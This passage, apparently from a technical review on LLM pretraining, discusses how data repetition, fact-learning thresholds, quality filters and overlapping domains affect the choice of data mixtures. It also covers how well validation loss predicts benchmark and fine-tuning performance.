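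A best share that drifts as runs get longer is a warning sign. The best share of the scarce corpus fell steadily without matching but stayed almost constant with it. A developer who sees the drift can extrapolate it. At 1.17 billion parameters, extrapolating a line through the results at two run lengths missed the best share by 9 percentage points, but it required training each mixture on 19% of a full run's tokens instead of 6%.

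Matching the full run's number of repeats is not enough when the proxy also has fewer parameters. In Zhou and colleagues' full runs, the best number of repeats was about 24 for the smallest model and 5 for the two largest, although all were trained on the same number of tokens. The study of repetition counts also found that larger models do best with fewer repeats. When a corpus of 100 million tokens was fixed at 80% of the training data, using the best count for an 80-million-parameter model to train a 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 on medical papers and 2.49 on court opinions.

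Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the opposite. The best number of repeats rose slightly with model size when they increased training tokens and unique domain data in proportion to it. The results are consistent if small models tolerate more repetition mainly because they have less capacity for a given number of tokens. A good proxy would therefore match the target in both repeats and tokens per parameter, and its best repeat count would be slightly below the target's.

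The best count also depends on the domain, and was around five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Li and colleagues report a correlation of −0.94 between the best count and a domain's lowest loss, but this is a rough guide because it is based on only four domains.

When matching is impractical, small runs can still narrow the options. The study of repetition counts used the trends between 35 million and 80 million parameters to shortlist three of seven counts for each of the two corpora. The shortlists included the best count at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. At 520 million, this procedure would have taken 66% less computation than testing all seven.

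Repetition affects the predictions of mixing laws, black-box regressions, and the additive and joint laws whenever the small runs repeat a corpus less than the target run will. Methods that combine single-domain experts trained for a fixed length have the same weakness. Distance measures don't account for repetition.

### Facts that a model learns only above a threshold

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found cases where what a model learns from a domain changes almost abruptly as the domain's share changes. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five random attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with web text. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture and asked them to complete the attributes. Because the attributes are random, a model can reliably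 get them right only by memorising them.

A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including 320,000 biographies, had near-zero accuracy at every share of biographies from 10% to 25% of the training data. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. When the share was fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then climbed above 60% past a critical size. Validation loss showed a similar transition, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the pattern.

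Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model had still learned almost nothing from them after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

Like Dai and Zheng, Gu and colleagues explain their results by competition for a model's limited capacity. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 0.05 or the loss on web text by 0.01. If biographies make up a share $h$ of the training data, using the unit to store facts lowers the average loss by $0.05h$, while using it for web text lowers the average loss by $0.01(1-h)$. Storing facts is the better use only when $h$ exceeds about 17%. A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so another unit might lower its web loss by only 0.002. Its threshold would be about 4%.

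If the loss on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$ with capacity $M$, the gain from another unit of capacity falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The minimum frequency at which a fact is worth storing should fall at the same rate. Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha + 1$ as 1.28 from the web loss and measured the threshold's exponent as 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

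CAMEL, the law that Li and colleagues based on the same idea, has no threshold. Under its power laws, the first unit of capacity given to any domain reduces loss very sharply, so every domain with a positive share of the mixture gets some capacity. Random facts differ because each one takes up about as much capacity as the last and reduces loss by about as much.

A curve fitted below the threshold cannot predict where the jump will occur. Suppose a developer tries shares of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% and gets the same loss on biographies each time. A threshold at 30% and one at 60% would both produce these results. Fitting the exponential law to them would give coefficients that make the share irrelevant, and decision trees would also predict the same loss at higher shares.

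Extrapolating downwards from above the threshold also fails. Gu and colleagues measured how many training steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above, then extended a power law and an exponential fitted to those results down to 25%. The true number was more than 2.9 times the power-law prediction and more than twice the exponential one.

Any estimator fitted to small models can therefore make a domain look useless when a larger model would learn from it. Combining single-domain experts is likely to overstate a domain's value instead. An expert trained only on biographies can memorise them, so averaging its predictions with those of a web expert suggests that biographies help at every share of the mixture.

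A flat loss over a wide range of shares is a warning sign of a threshold, especially if the same small model learns the domain well at a very high share. The developer can then look for the threshold at several model sizes and extrapolate it, since it appears to follow a power law.

Gu and colleagues also tested two ways to get facts above the threshold. The first was to discard part of the corpus so that the remaining facts appeared more often. A 410-million-parameter model trained with all 1.28 million biographies gave almost no correct answers. Keeping 50% of the biographies raised accuracy to 37%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. The second method was to add short restatements of the facts. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding restatements equal to 30% of the original tokens, while holding the biographies' share of the training mixture constant, increased the number of learned facts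 20-fold.

The first remedy suggests a possible problem with matching repeats. Shrinking a corpus to one-sixteenth keeps the number of views per fact the same but makes each remaining fact 16 times as frequent. The short run may be above the threshold even if the full run is below it. Zhou and colleagues did not test for this.

Jumps are probably less visible in most real domains. Wikipedia, for example, contains facts of very different frequency and difficulty, each with its own threshold, and averaging over them can produce a smooth curve. This may be why smooth mixing laws fit ordinary domains well. Jumps are more likely to show when a developer measures only a particular set of rare facts, because there is less averaging.

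### Filters that change the scaling curve

Developers often change a domain's text while they are choosing its share of the mixture. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied such changes with QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets made from one web crawl. Fourteen came from filtering or removing duplicates, and nine contained text rewritten by a language model. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results for each dataset.

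All five constants changed. Over one sequence of filters, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.26 to 0.44. A tenfold increase in parameters removes 45% of the loss due to limited model size when the exponent is 0.26, and 64% when it is 0.44. The fitted curves crossed often, so the best filter for small models was often not the best for large ones.

This can make any estimator that ranks versions of a domain at one scale unreliable, as well as the additive and joint laws, which use the same exponents for every mixture. The warning sign is a gap between versions that changes with model size or training length. Ardalani and colleagues recommend fitting a separate scaling curve to each version.

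The evidence for changed exponents is weaker than one would expect from the number of runs. Across the filtered datasets, each exponent had a rank correlation of about 0.9 or more with its coefficient. Fitting errors also produce this pattern, because increasing a coefficient and its exponent together can leave the curve nearly unchanged over the measured range. Some fitted values of $E$ are also implausibly low, down to 0.05, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Some of the crossings at very large scales may therefore result from fitting errors.

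Repetition can also change which filter works best. In the quality experiments of Sedova and colleagues, documents from the 95th to the 99th percentile gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens. After that, a larger pool that started at the 90th percentile did better. With pools five times as large, this change came at 14 billion tokens, and with pools ten times as large it did not happen within 30 billion. When all the pools were the same size, the strictest filter was best throughout. A developer can therefore shrink the pools to match the number of repeats in the target run before concluding that a filter stops working at scale.

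### Domains that contain the same text

Domains with different names can share many documents. Liu and colleagues started with 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of the web. Removing near-duplicates across all the snapshots left 3.7 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the original.

Overlap between corpora makes the formula for repeated data give the wrong answer. Suppose two web corpora have 100 billion tokens each and share 60 billion of them. A run that takes 200 billion tokens from each corpus appears to use all the text twice, but it trains on the shared text four times, and there are only 140 billion unique tokens.

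Some mixing laws are also inaccurate when domains overlap. If two domains are identical, moving some of the mixture from one to the other changes nothing. The exponential law can represent this by giving both domains the same coefficient, and CAMEL can by describing both as the same blend of hidden domains. BiMix instead predicts a higher loss on the domain whose share falls. The additive law is correct only if its exponents for both domains are 1. Otherwise, its prediction depends on how the developer divided the data.

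If exchanging one domain for another in small runs hardly changes any validation loss, the two domains may overlap. They may also be different but equally useful, so the developer still has to compare the documents. The comparison has to cover paraphrases as well as exact copies, since earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that paraphrases can also cause overfitting.

The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates across all domains before counting tokens and choosing each domain's share. Ardalani and colleagues found that removing exact copies left 83% of the data and reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss about 100-fold. Removing near-copies as well reduced it further. These savings are extrapolated from fitted curves far beyond the largest training runs, so their size is very uncertain. The experiments also measured only the benefit to the trained model, and did not test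 whether removing shared text makes mixture predictions more accurate. Zhou and colleagues deliberately used sources that did not overlap, so their results don't show how well matching repeats works when sources share text.

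## From validation loss to performance on tasks

Most of the estimators described so far predict a loss, but developers usually want a model that answers questions, solves problems or writes code. A correct loss prediction can still lead them to choose the wrong mixture, because the validation text may not represent the intended use, or the number of correct answers may not rise as the average loss falls.

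### Two validation targets, two mixtures

Shukor and colleagues used their additive law to choose two mixtures, one to minimize the average loss over the training domains and the other to minimize the loss on OpenHermes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. Each model had the lowest loss on the target its mixture was chosen for, but the two scored differently on standard tests. The table compares them with models trained on equal shares of the domains and on their natural proportions.

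| | Average loss | OpenHermes loss | Equal shares | Natural proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web pages | 37.2% | 64.7% | 28.6% | 78.9% |
| Share of Wikipedia | 17.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32 | 37 | 30 | 25 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Average of six other tests | 63.2 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 63.5 |

Averaging the loss over the training domains gives Wikipedia as much weight as the much larger CommonCrawl, which helps explain Wikipedia's 17% share. Yet the model with 1% Wikipedia did better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Repeated Wikipedia text probably doesn't explain this, because 17% of 150 billion tokens is only slightly more than all the Wikipedia text in SlimPajama. OpenHermes consists of instructions and answers, so a low loss on it may reflect skills that the tests also require.

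The advantage of the OpenHermes mixture comes almost entirely from MMLU and BoolQ. On the six other tests, the two optimised mixtures have the same average, and the natural proportions do slightly better. Scores on MMLU and BoolQ are low. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and always answering yes gets about 62% on BoolQ, more than three of the four models achieved. With one model per mixture, the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

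### Why accuracy can depart from loss

Average loss counts every token equally, while a task score may depend on only a few. Suppose one token in a 100-token text is the answer to a question. Compared with the current mixture, mixture X lowers the loss on each of the other 99 tokens by 0.02, and mixture Y lowers only the loss on the answer, from 1.5 to 0.5. The average loss falls more with X (0.020) than with Y (0.010), but only Y raises the probability of the right answer, from 22% to 61%.

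Accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 25%, it still gets a multiple-choice question wrong if another answer has 30%. A further small improvement can then correct many answers at once.

These effects matter for choosing a mixture because models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities only when their training data are the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training data determine how losses on different datasets and tasks relate to one another, and that model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture generally have little effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on this regularity to compare network designs by loss alone, but they warn that it fails when the data change, which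 happens in any comparison of mixtures.

Some changes to the data preserve the relation between validation loss and task accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding a training dataset, using models of different sizes. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tasks against validation loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. Such strategies may have less effect on what a model learns than replacing encyclopedia articles with code would.

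*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found looser agreement between loss and accuracy across eight training configurations for models with 150 million parameters. Every configuration with augmented data exceeded the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but loss and accuracy ranked the configurations differently. A loss difference of 0.05 corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and many candidate mixtures differ in loss by less than 0.05.

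### Irregular trends across tasks

A common way to predict accuracy is to predict the loss first and then convert it with a fitted curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier results for 46 tasks. For 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. For the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, showed no trend or worsened as the loss fell.

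The 39% figure describes trends across model sizes, so it does not mean that choosing by loss gives the wrong mixture 61% of the time. The same paper's comparison of two training corpora is more relevant to mixtures. It compared the web collection C4 with RedPajama, which also includes code and books. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, models trained on either corpus had the same accuracy at the same loss on C4 text. When the validation set was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much more accurate at a given loss, probably because RedPajama's code lowers the loss on programs without helping with everyday passages. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversations, changing the validation set reversed which corpus looked better.

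The details of a test can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both the DataDecide group and another research group had used. Accuracy on Commonsense QA improved smoothly as the loss fell in the DataDecide models but rose and fell in the other group's. The groups had used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Mixtures compared at a single model size may cover an even narrower range, which would make it harder to check whether loss predicts the score.

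### CAMEL's mapping from many losses to accuracy

Li and colleagues combine losses from many validation sets, because a benchmark can require several abilities. CAMEL, their capacity-based mixing law, predicts loss from the mixture and model size. A second formula converts losses into accuracy on benchmark $b$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_b = C_b + \frac{A_b}{1+\exp\big(\sum_i k_{bi}L_i + B_b\big)}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on validation set $i$, and $k_{bi}$ is that set's weight for the benchmark. When the weights are positive, accuracy approaches $C_b$ at very high losses and rises towards $C_b + A_b$ as the weighted sum of losses falls. The curve is S-shaped, so the effect of a given reduction in loss depends on the starting accuracy. With $C_b = 25$ and $A_b = 60$, lowering the weighted sum by 0.25 adds 3.7 points to an accuracy of 55%, but only 0.8 points to an accuracy of 28%.

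Li and colleagues fitted the formula separately to 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used 100 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) covering several model sizes and training lengths. They fitted it to 80 checkpoints and predicted the accuracy of the other 20, with low error on every benchmark. An accurate fit required losses on more than 200 validation sets. A separate mixing law for each loss would have too many constants, so they fitted CAMEL to the weighted sum $\sum_i k_{bi}L_i$ instead, once per benchmark.

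The low error applies to checkpoints similar to those used for fitting. When a model grows or trains longer, most of its losses fall together, which makes it hard to tell which losses matter for a benchmark. With more than 200 weights and 80 checkpoints, many sets of weights can fit equally well. A new mixture may lower some losses and raise others, and the predictions then depend on which of these sets was used.

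For example, suppose two validation sets have equal losses at every fitted checkpoint. Three versions of the formula all have $C_b = 25$, $A_b = 60$ and $B_b = -15$, and the weights in each version add up to 6, so all three give the same accuracy for every fitted checkpoint. The table shows their predictions for a checkpoint with both losses at 2.5 and for a new mixture that lowers one loss to 2.4 and raises the other to 2.6.

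| Weights | Losses 2.5 and 2.5 | Losses 2.4 and 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 55.0% | 63.7% |
| 3 and 3 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 0 and 6 | 55.0% | 46.3% |

Testing on models trained on very different mixtures would reveal the problem, but testing on more checkpoints of the same kind would not. The 11 mixtures that Li and colleagues used to fit CAMEL vary little, since they are all close to a single reference mixture.

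The experiment with a 55-billion-parameter model tests the chosen mixture, not the accuracy predictions. CAMEL's mixture beat the exponential law's only because of HumanEval, a programming test with 15% of the weight, on which CAMEL's model scored 45.1% and the other model 35.3%. Without HumanEval, the exponential law's mixture would be slightly ahead. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of about four points. The results on seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues did not use to choose the mixture are stronger evidence for CAMEL, whose model had the highest average accuracy on them.

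### Predicting the loss on correct answers

Another option is to predict the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. In the Olmix study, Chen and colleagues measure this loss in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives an eight-byte answer a probability of 1/16, its loss is 4/8, or 0.5 bits per byte. This measure can distinguish between small models even when they rarely answer correctly, but it ignores the probabilities of the wrong answers.

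*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a scaling law directly to the loss on each benchmark. The first-order version can be written as

$$L_b = E_b + \frac{A_b}{N^{\alpha_b}} + \frac{B_b}{D^{\beta_b}}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \gamma_{bi}\,h_i\ln(h_iD)\Big)$$

where $\gamma_{bi}$ describes how useful domain $i$ is for benchmark $b$. Only the last term depends on the mixture, so the best mixture maximises the sum inside the exponential and does not depend on model size. If every $\gamma_{bi}$ is positive, the sum is a convex function of the shares and is highest when all the data come from one domain, as with the exponential law for a single validation domain.

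### Predicting results after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model before using it, and fine-tuning can change which model performs best. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task. The table shows how often each indicator correctly predicted which model in a pair would perform better after fine-tuning, across the 1,225 possible pairs.

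| Indicator before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity when filling gaps in text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with documents, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Next-token perplexity did worse than random guessing. Zeng and colleagues tested the classifier slightly differently, fitting it to 30 models and testing it on pairs of the other 20, across 20 random splits. The classifier was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest differences after fine-tuning, but close to chance for the fifth with the smallest. It was still useful for shortlisting, because the best model was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest.

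The poor result for perplexity is weak evidence about mixtures. Of the 50 models, 35 used the same mixture and differed only in their learning rate and training objective. Only ten had changed domain shares, and just 30 of the 1,225 pairs of models differed only in their mixture. The five models trained only to fill gaps in text had worse next-token perplexity than the five trained only to predict the next token, but they scored 70 to 75 on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning, while the next-token models scored 70 to 71. Perplexity may be much more reliable for a developer who keeps the training objective fixed.

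### Scoring small models on worked solutions

Small models often answer benchmark questions no better than chance, so their accuracy says little about their training data. In May 2026, Patel and colleagues proposed giving a model a worked solution and measuring how well it predicts each token. The model only has to follow the solution, not find it. They defined ten statistics $m_t$ for a token and eight weights $w_t$, which combine into 80 proxy metrics of the form

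$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy was the best metric for ranking corpora. Its $m_t$ is 1 if the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens and 0 otherwise, and its $w_t$ gives more weight to common tokens.

Patel and colleagues tested whether the metrics could predict how DataDecide's 25 corpora rank at 1 billion parameters, using models with 4 million to 90 million parameters and solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best metric ordered more than 85% of the corpus pairs correctly with about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter target. Ranking the corpora by the small models' accuracy required roughly 10,000 times as much compute, more than a tenth of the target's, to do as well.

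A separate experiment compared the metrics with ordinary loss on 18 existing models and six difficult reasoning benchmarks. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with benchmark accuracy, while a learned combination of the 80 metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit. These models differ in architecture, data and later training, so the result does not show how well loss would rank mixtures.

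The 85% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues chose the best of the 80 metrics using the same corpora they tested it on. The experiment with 18 models gives an idea of the effect, as the best single metric had a correlation of 0.62 when they selected it using all six benchmarks, but 0.54 when they selected it on some benchmarks and tested it on others. The best metric also differed between uses, and the test on corpora did not include reasoning benchmarks. It is still unclear whether the metrics can distinguish mixtures that differ by only a few percentage points.

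### Choosing a validation set

A validation set should cover the model's main uses, such as conversation, code and factual questions. Relying on one kind of text is risky. *Domain2Vec* uses loss on the web pages of Pile-CC as a proxy for task performance because Liu and colleagues had found that this loss correlated best with their task scores, but it could be a poor proxy for a programming assistant's performance. Recording the loss on each part of the validation set separately lets a developer later change how much each part counts without repeating the training runs.

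The search for a mixture can also overfit a small validation set. *FastMix* (2026) proposes rewarding mixtures with more even domain shares and including the training loss in the search target. However, including the training loss can favour domains that are easy to predict over those that are useful.

The validation set must also be large enough to detect small differences between mixtures. Documents vary in difficulty, but much of this variation cancels out when two models are tested on the same documents. Zhou and colleagues use this in a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the documents and computes the loss difference on each sample. Suppose losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across documents, but the difference between two models has a standard deviation of only 0.05. With 1,000 documents, the standard error of the difference is 0.0016 if both models are tested on the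 same documents and 0.022 if each is tested on a separate sample. A gap of 0.01 would be detectable only with the shared documents. The bootstrap does not measure variation between training runs.

Validation documents should not appear in the training data, even as close copies. If 5% of them also occur in one training domain, and memorisation lowers the loss on those documents from 2.5 to 0.5, the average loss falls by 0.1. That drop could exceed the real differences between mixtures and favour the domain with the copies. The same applies to benchmark questions and their answers.

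Before relying on a validation loss, a developer can train a few small models on different mixtures and plot each model's task results against its validation loss. If the points for different mixtures lie on separate curves, the developer can't choose between those mixtures by validation loss alone. For tasks that small models can't do, the loss on correct answers or a score on worked solutions can replace accuracy. The developer should also hold out some tasks and not use them to choose the validation set, its weights or the mixture. If the chosen mixture beats a simple baseline on the tasks used for selection but not on the held-out tasks, the search has probably overfitted to the tasks used for selection.
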